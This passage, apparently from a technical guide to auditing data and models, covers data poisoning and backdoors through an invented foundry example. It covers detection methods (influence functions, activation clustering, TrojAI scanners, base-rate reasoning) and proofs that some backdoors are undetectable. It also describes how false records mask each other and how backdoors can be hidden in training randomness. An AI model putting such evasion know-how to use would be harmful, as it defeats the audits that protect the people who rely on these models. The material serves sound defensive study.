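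$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2} = \frac{14}{50} = 0.28$$

The new line is $y = 1.68 + 0.28x$. For an order of 8,000 castings, the line fitted to clean data predicts eight weeks, while the poisoned line predicts just under four.

The table gives each record's absolute residual and its leave-one-out error, which is the record's distance from a line fitted to all the other records. The last column gives the leave-one-out error after the foundry has entered the false record twice.

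| Record | Residual | Leave-one-out error | Leave-one-out error, false record entered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.96 | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| (2,2) | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| (3,3) | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| (4,4) | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| (10,4), false | 0.48 | 6.00 | 0.48 |

The false record is closer to the line than two of the honest records and as close as a third. Least squares penalises large gaps heavily, so a record far from the others on the horizontal axis pulls the line towards itself and ends up with a small residual. An auditor who removed the worst-fitting record would delete (4,4). The slope would still be 0.28, the false record's residual would shrink to 0.18, and (3,3) would be removed next. Repeating the procedure would remove the honest records one after another.

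The leave-one-out error reveals the false record, because the line through the other four predicts ten weeks for 10,000 castings. But if the foundry enters the record twice, the remaining copy keeps the line close to the false value when the auditor leaves the other out, and the test flags (1,1) and (4,4) instead. An outlier test on order size wouldn't help with so few records, because the two copies raise the standard deviation to about 4,000 castings, so each is only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. Among hundreds of genuine orders for 1,000 to 4,000 castings, the test would flag both copies, but it would also flag the firm's first genuine order for 10,000. The auditor couldn't tell a false record from a genuine one by the numbers alone and would have to look for the castings in the goods-in log.

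### Estimating each record's influence

Retraining a model 100,000 times, leaving out a different image each time, would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. The auditor chooses a test case $t$, such as a photograph of a cracked housing that the camera passed, and estimates how the error on it would change if training record $z$ counted slightly more:

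$$I(z, t) = -\nabla \ell(t, \hat{\theta})^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(z, \hat{\theta})$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ stands for the trained parameters. The gradient $\nabla \ell(z, \hat{\theta})$ measures how the error on record $z$ changes as the parameters change, and $H$ measures the curvature of the average training error at $\hat{\theta}$. Together they give an estimate of how much $z$ shifted the parameters, and the gradient for $t$ converts that shift into a change in the error on $t$. A large positive result means the record made the mistake on $t$ worse. The auditor then ranks the records by this result and inspects those at the top.

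The method suits an investigation better than a routine check because it needs a known mistake to start from. If a cracked housing has failed in a customer's pump, the auditor can look for the training images that led the inspection model to pass it. Without a known mistake, the auditor can compute self-influence, the effect that a record has on the model's error on that same record. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that mislabelled examples often score high because the model has to adjust more to fit them. In its test on images of digits, many of the top-ranked examples were ambiguous or badly distorted, so a reviewer should expect to find many legitimate but difficult images.

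*Detectability without Interference* (2026) derives the formula by assuming a strongly convex error, which means that the error surface is shaped like a single bowl. Neural networks don't have such a surface, and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites research showing that the estimates become unreliable for them. A second assumption is that each poisoned record has an unusually large effect. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) relies on this when it ranks the training records of a text-summarising model by their average influence on 1,000 clean documents. It uses the ranking only as a first filter before checking what the texts mean, which seems wise given how easily two false records masked each other in the regression example.

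*f-INE* (2025) added biased instructions about Joe Biden to a language model's fine-tuning dataset and ranked all the records by influence. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for an older method and 20% expected by chance. With the same performance, the invented firm would still have to inspect 20,000 images to find about 30 of the 50 poisoned ones.

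### Defences for regression models

Regression models predict a quantity, such as a delivery time, and manufacturers use them for predictive maintenance and quality control. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested six defences against poisoning of these models, including their own, BayesClean.

| Defence | Method | Main assumption |
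|---|---|---|
| TRIM | Fit the model, keep the records with the smallest errors, refit and repeat | Poisoned records have larger errors than clean ones |
| Huber | Give large errors less weight | Poisoned records have large errors |
| SEVER | Look for records whose pull on the parameters is unusual | Poisoned records pull unusually hard |
| Proda | Fit models to many small random groups and keep the best result | At least one group is clean |
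| DUTI | Find the records that most affect the error on trusted data | A small trusted dataset exists |
| BayesClean | Estimate a range around each prediction and reject records outside it | Clean records lie closer to the prediction than poisoned ones, relative to the model's uncertainty |

Most of these methods also need to know the share of poisoned records in advance, which no auditor would. BayesClean doesn't.

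The researchers used four public datasets, with 3,361 training records on loan interest rates, 1,599 on heart disease, 253 on Boston house prices and 9,868 on the energy use of household appliances. Their attacker knew the data and the model but not the defence, and could replace up to 45% of the training records. The attack balanced damage against the risk of detection:

$$\max \; \alpha \cdot \text{damage} - (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{detection risk}$$

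With $\alpha = 1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ mostly about stealth. The researchers measured how much each defence reduced the model's error on clean test data, compared with using no defence. They didn't report what share of the poisoned records each defence found.

Against the stealthiest attacks, most defences made the model worse than leaving the poisoned records in. Even against the crudest attacks, some helped only when less than about 15% of the records were poisoned. In a small constructed example, TRIM rejected several genuine records and none of the false ones, as residual screening did with the five delivery records. In another, TRIM was given the exact number of records to reject but still began to miss poisoned ones when about 24% of the records were poisoned. By then the false records had moved the line so far that the clean ones fitted it no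 better than the false ones did.

BayesClean usually did better than the other defenses once poisoning exceeded 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI also did well on most datasets because it used trusted records, but it did poorly on the Boston data, where it had only eight. Neural networks were harder to defend than linear models.

The experiments probably made several defences look worse by having them reject too many records. Because the attacks poisoned up to 45% of the records, the researchers set the defences that need a fixed number to reject 40% every time. At 5% poisoning, at least seven in eight of the rejected records are clean, and losing that much good data can itself harm a model. An auditor would flag far fewer records but wouldn't know the right number, and a firm that cleans its data automatically could end up with a worse forecast and a false sense of security.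 The auditor should therefore ask for the model's error on trusted records before and after the cleaning.

### Patterns inside the model

Many detectors work on the numbers that a trained model computes to describe each image, because an outlier test on raw pixels would mostly find odd lighting. According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), this can work because, as a model learns to connect a trigger with the attacker's label, its descriptions of the poisoned images become more alike and move in a common direction away from its descriptions of clean images with that label.

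Two standard methods look for this movement. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, describes and tests both. For spectral signatures, the auditor trains a model on the suspect data, takes the descriptions $a_i$ of all the images with one label, and subtracts their average $\bar{a}$. The next step is to find the direction $v$ along which the descriptions vary most. Each image's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

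$$s_i = \big\langle a_i - \bar{a},\; v \big\rangle^2$$

The auditor inspects the images with the highest scores. This method relies on the trigger causing more variation among images with the same label than anything else does. In a factory, a new lamp or a second casting mould might easily cause more.

For activation clustering, the auditor compresses each description to ten numbers and uses a standard algorithm to divide the images with one label into two groups. The algorithm always produces two groups, even from clean data, so Tamang's version flags the smaller one only if it contains at most 35% of the images with that label. This assumes that poisoned images form a group of their own and are a minority.

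Tamang tested both methods on chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, a public set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten equal classes. The attack put a small white square on some images and gave them the attacker's label. On the X-rays, clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images at every poisoning rate. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, in which the poisoned share of the target class is calculated from the class sizes.

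| Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of the target class | Success of the backdoor | Poisoned images found by clustering | AUROC of spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 |

At 10% poisoning, half of the images with the target label were poisoned, and clustering flagged nothing. This fits the 35% limit, although Tamang didn't check how the algorithm had divided the images. The score for spectral signatures also fell almost to 0.5, the level of guessing, and Tamang could not explain why. A firm relying on these two tests could have missed a backdoor that worked 97% of the time.

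Clustering also produced false positives on clean data. Tamang trained five models on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 photographs, changing only the random starting point. Clustering flagged nothing with three of the models, but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images with the other two. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with several training runs and be suspicious of any result that appears in only one.

The invented firm has the opposite problem to the one at 10% poisoning. If 95,000 of its images are labelled "sound" and 50 of those are poisoned, the poisoned share of the class is about 0.05%. The lowest share in Tamang's experiments, on the X-rays, was about 3.7%, roughly 70 times higher. If the 95,000 photographs are split into two large groups, the groups will probably differ by foundry or lighting, and the poisoned images could be in either. The high detection rates at 1% poisoning are therefore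 weak evidence that detection would work in a factory with two labels and few altered images.

Results also vary widely with the attack. In the comparison in *RPP* (2026), spectral signatures found 93.1% of the poisoned images in a simple patch attack but only 12.1% in the Narcissus attack. Activation clustering found 97.8% and 9.3%, and against Narcissus it also flagged 26.7% of the clean images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, states that statistical filtering can be no better than the representation it works on. If the model represents a poisoned image of a housing in the same way as a clean one, no filter using those representations will separate them.

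### Comparison with trusted records

A set of records that the auditor knows to be clean gives the tests a more reliable baseline. The invented firm's own inspectors could make one by photographing housings and then cutting them open. Nobody who supplies or labels the training images should choose the set, because it must be free of the manipulation it is meant to reveal.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, present a method that uses about 30 trusted images for each label. It starts by training a model on the suspect data to get a description $h_i$ of each image. For every suspect image, it then mixes the descriptions of trusted images with the same label to match $h_i$ as closely as possible, and subtracts the mixture:

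$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j^{\text{trusted}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

The remainder $r_i$ is whatever the trusted images can't account for. The method looks for many remainders that point the same way within one label, because a single large remainder can come from something harmless, such as an unusual shadow in an unpoisoned photograph. It then checks whether this shared shift is far stronger for that label than for the others. If it is, the method flags the images that lie further along the shared direction than trusted images do.

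Yang and colleagues tested their detection method and eight others against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, and against nine of those attacks on two datasets with more classes. Their method found at least 98% of the poisoned images in every test, with average false-alarm rates of 0.2% to 2.0%. It flagged nothing in clean datasets. On every dataset, each of the other detectors missed more than a fifth of the poisoned images in at least one attack. One of them found every poisoned image in CIFAR-10 when the trigger was a meaningful feature of the picture, but found none for the same type of attack on another dataset.

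A method that finds nearly all the poisoned records can also flag many clean ones, which leaves a lot to inspect. In the patch attack on CIFAR-10, 500 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. The new method found 491 of them but also flagged about 505 clean images. After everything it flagged was deleted and the model was retrained, the backdoors worked less than 1% of the time on average. However, the method flags images only within labels it has marked as suspect. If it marked only the attacked label, it flagged about a tenth of that label's 5,000 clean images. Deleting that many is reasonable for a large public dataset, but a factory with only a few hundred photographs of a rare defect might not want to lose a tenth of them.

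The method assumes that the attacker targets a single label and that there are other labels to compare it with. In its published form, the comparison can't work when the only labels are "sound" and "defective". It measures how far each label's shift lies from the median, in units of the typical distance from the median, and requires a score above 10. With two labels, both shifts are equally far from the median, so that distance is also the typical distance. The scores are therefore always +1 and −1, however badly the data is poisoned. Dropping this step doesn't solve the problem, because average false-alarm rates rose to between 47% and 63% without it.

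The invented firm could divide its images into smaller groups, for example by foundry and housing design, and compare them. This seems promising because a poisoned group could be compared with many clean ones, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it. The firm would also need about 30 trusted images for each group and label, and harmless differences between foundries might cause false alarms.

### A detection method with a proof

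Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that a successful trigger attack must leave a detectable trace. Their test needs one model trained on data known to be clean and another trained on the suspect data.

For each image, each model assigns a p-value to every label. The p-value is the share of reference records that fit the model at least as badly as the image would with that label. Labels with a p-value above a threshold $\epsilon$ form the model's prediction set. If the two models' sets have no label in common, the test flags the image.

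Suppose a housing has a crack and also the casting mark that serves as a trigger. The clean model might give "defective" a p-value of 0.60 and "sound" 0.01, while the suspect model gives "defective" 0.02 and "sound" 0.70. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, one set contains only "defective" and the other only "sound", so the test flags the image. The proof shows that this would rarely happen by chance. If both datasets were clean and independent, and the order of their records carried no information, the probability would be at most:

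$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^2$$

For a threshold of 0.05, that is 9.75%.

Esfandiari and colleagues tried the test on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, using patches as triggers. They scored 500 clean and 500 poisoned images that neither model had seen in training. With a threshold of 0.05 and 1% poisoning, the test missed 1.4% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 1.7% on GTSRB. It falsely flagged 1.6% of the clean images on CIFAR-10 and none on GTSRB. At 0.01% poisoning on GTSRB, the backdoor still worked 88% of the time and the test missed 27.5% of the poisoned images. The researchers chose new images to poison on every pass through the data, so the poisoning rates understate how many different images carried the patch.

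Witches' Brew is an attack that makes tiny changes to correctly labelled images so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. In an experiment with 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models, the attack succeeded 35% of the time, and a detection test had a miss rate of 9% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. These error rates are encouraging because a reviewer would have almost no chance of spotting such changes by eye.

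The guarantee is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the proof, an attack is effective only if the clean model's prediction set excludes the attacker's label and the poisoned model's set excludes every other label. This definition almost immediately implies that the two sets have no labels in common. The proof doesn't cover regression models or attacks that add new records to the dataset. It also requires clean data, and the researchers don't know how much. In their experiments, the clean data were the original training set, but a firm that had a clean version of all its images would train on that instead.

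The method fits a narrower case quite well. If the invented firm had checked its archive thoroughly in January, it could train one model on the January images and another on the current archive, then run every image added since January through both. An image on which the models strongly disagree deserves inspection, because it might be poisoned or show a new type of defect that the January model had never seen. The published detection rates may not apply here, because the second model would already have trained on the images it was being used to check.

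### Counts and percentages

An audit criterion can set its limit as a percentage, as in the earlier example of a second check on any outside party that contributes more than 1% of the training records. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, calls such limits into question. The researchers trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger models, up to about 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

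In these tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor in every size of model, although the largest read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoors from the initial training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

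If this holds for other models, a percentage limit becomes weaker as the dataset grows. With a 1% limit, a contributor can supply 1,000 images to an archive of 100,000 without a second check. When the archive reaches a million, the same contributor can supply 10,000, while the number needed for a backdoor may have hardly changed. Even in the smaller archive, 250 records are only 0.25% of the total.

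The figure of 250 doesn't apply to cameras, and image attacks can need fewer poisoned images. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a backdoor worked more than 80% of the time after the attacker altered 50 of 50,000 training images. Those 50 were a tenth of the images with the target label, which may be why so few were enough.

In a forecasting model, honest records can dilute the effect of a false one because they contradict it. In the regression example, one false record among four honest ones cut the slope from 1 to 0.28. If each honest record appeared 100 times, the same false record would cut it only to 0.92. In an image model, however, clean images that don't contain a trigger do little to make the model unlearn it. The invented firm should therefore limit both the number and the share of records that one party can contribute without a second check, and apply whichever limit is reached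 first. No study gives the right number for an inspection camera, so the firm would have to choose one cautiously.

Some attacks on language models may be impossible to stop by inspecting the data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes one that survived all 11 data-level defences tested, and recommends also examining the model after training.

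## Finding tampering in a finished model

Some poisoned records get past every screening of the training data, and a dishonest integrator can change a model's parameters without touching the data. The auditor may therefore have to look for tampering in the finished model. Existing tests find many common backdoors, but they often fail on unfamiliar kinds of model, and for some models there is a proof that no practical test can work.

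### Why a good test score says little

A backdoor changes a model's answers only when the trigger is present. If a share $q$ of the test images contain the trigger, the backdoor can change the measured accuracy by at most $q$, and in an ordinary test set $q$ is zero. Testing the hypothetical pump-housing maker's camera on another 20,000 ordinary photographs would therefore not reveal a backdoor.

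*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company could have built in a backdoor that gets any application approved when the last digits of the requested amount are changed, and could sell this service to applicants. Random checks would miss the backdoor because hardly any honest application contains the right digits.

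Testing every possible trigger is also impractical. A black-and-white patch of 5 by 5 pixels has $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible patterns, and it could be anywhere in the picture.

### Four ways to test a model

Much of the evidence on testing finished models comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes dozens of detectors. Most try to reconstruct the trigger or look for traces of tampering in the model's parameters. Auditors can also test suspected triggers directly or compare the model with a related model they trust.

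In **targeted behavioural testing**, the auditor guesses what an attacker might have used as a trigger and tries it. At the invented firm, the auditor could photograph cracked housings with and without each foundry's casting mark, a sticker or a chalk line. If the camera rejects a housing without the mark but passes the same housing with it, the mark is probably the cause. A few housings per mark are usually enough, because most backdoors in experiments work nearly every time. The auditor only needs to be able to query the model, but the test can't find a trigger that nobody thought of.

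**Trigger reconstruction.** Here a computer searches for the trigger. For each label $t$, it looks for a small patch that makes the model give that label to almost any picture:

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m \odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The $x_i$ are clean photographs, $p$ is a pattern, and the mask $m$ sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The first term is small when the model labels the covered photographs $t$. The second term penalises large patches, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

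A large enough patch can make any model misclassify an image, so only an unusually small one is suspicious. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, compares the sizes of the patches it finds for each label. A camera with only two labels, "sound" and "defective", yields just two patches, which is too few to show what size is normal. The auditor would have to compare them with patches from cameras known to be clean.

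Small patches can also fool clean models. If every cow in a model's training images stands on grass, the model may label anything on grass as a cow. Such shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, caused many false alarms. One remedy, Ex-Ray, checks whether a reconstructed trigger reproduces only the ordinary differences between two labels. It improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17% to 41%.

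Reconstructing a trigger is harder for language models because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted gradually. BAIT, a method from one of the TrojAI teams, searches for the attacker's chosen response instead. Once a tampered model has begun that response, it tends to finish it even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to one continuation across many prompts. In tests on 125 language models, its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. But BAIT relies on the response being a fixed text, so it would probably miss a backdoor that made the invented firm's offer reader praise one supplier in different words each time.

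Some detectors look for tampering in a model's weights, the parameters that set how strongly one part of a network influences another. They calculate statistics of the weights, then use a classifier trained on models known to be clean or tampered with to judge whether the suspect model has been altered. They can do this without running the model or having any input data.

One detector examines only the final layer. A backdoored model must assign the attacker's label to almost any picture containing the trigger, so the weights leading to that label tend to have a larger sum than those for other labels. The detector flags a label whose sum is an outlier, which again requires more than two labels. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) also examines the final layer and reports over 97% accuracy on its own benchmark, at about a millisecond per model. This is fast enough to scan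 a whole repository, but an attacker who knows the method could try to keep the weights looking normal.

Comparing weights across models is also difficult because two networks can do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, so weights at the same position may be unrelated. Sorting the weights by size removes this problem but discards information about position. For small digit-reading networks trained from scratch, sorting raised one detector's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. In a TrojAI round that used ResNet, a standard model type, sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80.

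An auditor can also record a model's activations, the values it computes internally as it processes an input. In one TrojAI experiment on language models, a simple classifier used these activations to detect when a backdoor was active, with an average AUROC of 0.935 at the best layer. The classifier learned from inputs containing the known trigger, so the method is better for monitoring a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

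**Comparison with a reference model.** If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a published one, the auditor can subtract the original parameters and examine only the changes. Reese and colleagues found that this made detection much easier. The invented firm could do this because its camera model started from a public download. The comparison would miss a backdoor already in the download, and the auditor would need examples of honest fine-tuning to know which changes are normal.

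When no related models exist, the auditor can make some by training "student" models to imitate the suspect model's answers. In one TrojAI method, the statistical differences between the students and the original were larger when the original had been tampered with.

| Test | Access to the model | Clean data | What else it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Queries | A few examples of each kind | Good guesses about the trigger | Triggers nobody thought of |
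| Trigger reconstruction | Usually the parameters | Examples with each label | A lot of computing time | Large, subtle or varying triggers |
| Weight analysis | The parameters | None | Usually many models known to be clean or tampered | Tampering in large or unfamiliar models |
| Internal activity | The model's internal values | Ordinary inputs | Often inputs with a known trigger | Unknown triggers |
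| Reference comparison | The parameters of both models | None, unless comparing answers | A trusted relative of the model | Backdoors already in the relative |

For the sealed camera described earlier, behavioural testing is the only one of these that the auditor can fully carry out.

### How the TrojAI detectors performed

TrojAI's testers, led by the US standards institute NIST, built 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged from networks with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table groups them by task. Its last column gives the best team's AUROC in each round for which the report lists results of trigger reconstruction and related methods.

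| Task | Models | Best AUROC per round |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 6,790 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Analysing text, such as finding names or answering questions | 6,882 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Cybersecurity, such as spotting malicious apps | 2,568 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| Steering an agent through a simulated world | 1,912 | 1.00 |
| Finding objects in images | 918 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Large language models | 194 | 1.00, in a single round |

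In each round, the teams received some models with the answers and developed a detector. NIST then ran the detector on hidden models, on machines without internet access, so that nobody could inspect those models by hand. For each model, the detector had to give a probability $p$ that it contained a backdoor. NIST first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, where $y$ is 1 for a tampered model and 0 for a clean one:

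$$-\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

Lower cross-entropy is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.69. The early target was half of that. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Giving a clean model a 0.999 probability of tampering scores 6.9, while giving it 0.9 scores 2.3. Teams therefore spent a lot of effort adjusting their probabilities. One team got the best cross-entropy of a round with a detector that output only 0 or 0.92, even though the team had another detector that was better at separating tampered models from clean ones.

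The programme later made AUROC its main measure. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the models, which avoids the problem with cross-entropy. However, an auditor can't tell from AUROC how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on the probability threshold the auditor sets for raising an alarm.

Neither of the two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger reconstruction, was always better. In the image-classification round of September 2022, a weight-analysis method scored 0.99 and the best listed trigger-reconstruction method scored 0.86. In the object-detection round of February 2023, the same weight-analysis method scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing, while trigger reconstruction reached 0.93. Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the more successful approach overall, especially for larger models.

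The perfect score for language models comes from a round with only 12 test models. If half were tampered with and a detector caught all six, its true detection rate could still be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. The final report describes detection in today's largest language models as unsolved.

#### Unfamiliar models

The testers ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other two rounds to see how well they worked on models they weren't designed for. One team's detector did well in its own round but poorly in the other two. Another team's detectors transferred better as the programme went on, and its last ones did well on one earlier round and reasonably well on the other. This was a fairly mild test because all three rounds involved the same task. Moving a method from images to language took the teams a lot of extra work.

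A detector for agents in a simulated world did better, scoring 0.99 in the round it was built for and 0.98 in a new environment without any adjustment. It measured how strongly an agent's decisions responded to its observations, which apparently depended little on the particular trigger.

The testers also found that detectors did badly on newer model designs and were sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Detection accuracy tended to be lower for models with few classes, so a camera with two labels may be harder to check. These findings are tentative, because one of the rounds they analysed had about 300 usable models to cover some 900 million possible combinations of settings.

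Most of the test models had triggers that worked reliably, but an attacker might not need a reliable trigger. A foundry would benefit even if only half of its cracked housings got through. The testers therefore tried the detectors on models with less reliable triggers. For question-answering models, AUROC typically fell by less than 0.05. For large language models, four detectors with perfect scores in the original round did worse, and the weakest did about as well as guessing. This comparison had only 12 tampered models, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

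#### Why the programme recommends several layers

The programme's results give good reasons not to rely on a scanner. Detectors miss some backdoors, attempts to remove a backdoor may leave part of it behind, and an attacker can enter at many points between data collection and deployment. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks of a model's provenance, filtering of live inputs, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. They also want organisations to have models tested by a dedicated team or a certification body before critical use.

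Using several checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. Two scanners that search for small patches will both miss a trigger spread faintly over the whole picture. Pressure-testing some of the housings that pass the camera inspection would catch cracks whatever the trigger looked like.

### What an alarm means when tampering is rare

About half of TrojAI's models contained backdoors, but the share in ordinary use is unknown and presumably far smaller. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is tampered with, and that a scanner has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Among 100,000 models, 100 are tampered with and the scanner flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are right, or about 1.9%. With $\pi$ for the share of tampered models, $d$ for the detection rate and $a$ for the false-alarm rate, the formula is:

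$$P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + a\,(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 1.9\%$$

The same scanner means something quite different when tampering is more common:

| Share of models tampered with | Chance of tampering after an alarm | Chance of tampering after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 0.05% |
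| 1 in 10 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 5% |

A better detection rate would hardly help. If one in 1,000 models has been tampered with, only 2.0% of the scanner's alarms would be right even if it caught every tampered model. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 49%. But testers would have to run a scanner on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show that its rate is that low, and the largest TrojAI test set had 504 models in all.

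A scanner whose alarms are false 98% of the time can still be useful if investigating an alarm costs much less than missing a backdoor. Suppose a thorough investigation costs the invented firm €2,000 and always finds a backdoor, while an undiscovered one would cost €1 million. Without a scan, the chance of a backdoor is 0.1%, so the expected loss is €1,000, which is less than the cost of investigating. An alarm raises the expected loss to nearly €19,000, so the firm should investigate, but it shouldn't accuse the integrator yet because the alarm is still probably false.

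The scanner is also useful for narrowing down a large collection, since the 5,090 flagged models include 95% of the tampered ones. It is more informative when the firm already has a reason to suspect tampering. If the firm learned that its integrator was secretly taking money from a foundry, it might put the chance of tampering at one in ten, and an alarm would raise that to 68%.

The scanner would be less useful as an automatic gate for the weekly forecasting model. With 52 scans a year, the firm could expect 2.6 false alarms, and staff might soon ignore them. A second scanner would help only if it made different mistakes. If its errors were independent and its rates the same, a second alarm would raise the chance of tampering from 1.9% to about 27%. But a natural shortcut in a clean model could easily trigger a false alarm in both scanners.

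All these figures are valid only if the 95% detection rate applies to the attack in question. The real rate might be close to zero against an attacker who has studied the scanner, and a pass would then be very little evidence that the model is free of tampering.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues proves that, under certain conditions, no practical scanner can work. It compares a model $h$ from honest training with a model $\tilde h$ from a malicious trainer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ satisfies:

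$$\Big|\Pr\big[D(\tilde h) = \text{alarm}\big] - \Pr\big[D(h) = \text{alarm}\big]\Big| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

The two probabilities are the scanner's detection rate and its false-alarm rate, so the definition means that a scanner flags tampered models hardly more often than clean ones. "Efficient" means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which covers every test an auditor could run on a large model.

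The paper has three main results, which differ in what the auditor can see and what the attacker controls.

| Auditor's access | Models covered | What the attacker manipulates | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | The finished model | One-way functions exist |
| All parameters and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features | Only the random numbers used in training | Certain lattice problems are hard |
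| All parameters and the training data | Simple networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron | Only the random numbers used in training | Sparse PCA is hard |

In every case the attacker is the trainer, such as the invented firm's integrator, or someone with the trainer's power over the model.

The assumptions are standard in cryptography and theoretical computer science, though nobody has proved them. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and almost all modern cryptography depends on such functions. Lattice problems involve finding short distances in a grid with many dimensions, and encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of these problems. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of the many variables in noisy data.

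The query-only result matters most for purchased equipment, because it applies to any classifier. If the auditor can only show pictures to a sealed camera, no efficient method of choosing them is guaranteed to expose a malicious vendor. The result doesn't guarantee that the tampering stays hidden from someone who opens the model file, so access to the file is still valuable.

When the auditor has full access to the model, the proof covers only simple networks in which the first layer stays random and training adjusts the rest. In these networks, the attacker can run the agreed training method on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor. The auditor therefore has to check where the random numbers came from, as well as the data and the code. The client could supply these numbers. The invented firm, for example, could choose the starting number for the integrator's random-number generator.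 This safeguard works only if the integrator follows a fixed procedure, because an integrator that also designs the training method has other ways to cheat.

The theorems show that no scanner is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model. They don't show that the backdoors attackers actually use are undetectable, and TrojAI's detectors found many of them. They also leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the random numbers would survive the further training that most networks get, and whether the full-access proof extends to deep networks like the one in the firm's camera. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the second question, describing backdoors that no algorithm could detect even with unlimited computing power.

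An attacker who can only alter training labels is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker can't make the rule for recognising triggers cryptographically secret. The attacker's examples have to teach the model the rule, so anyone with the same number of correctly labelled examples could learn it by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. When Kaneko made the rule cryptographically hard, both the attack and attempts to reconstruct the rule failed.

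This is of limited help to an auditor. The proof concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs. The invented firm might have some after an incident, but not in a routine audit. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the parameters directly or design the training pictures around a secret.

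### Removing a backdoor without finding it

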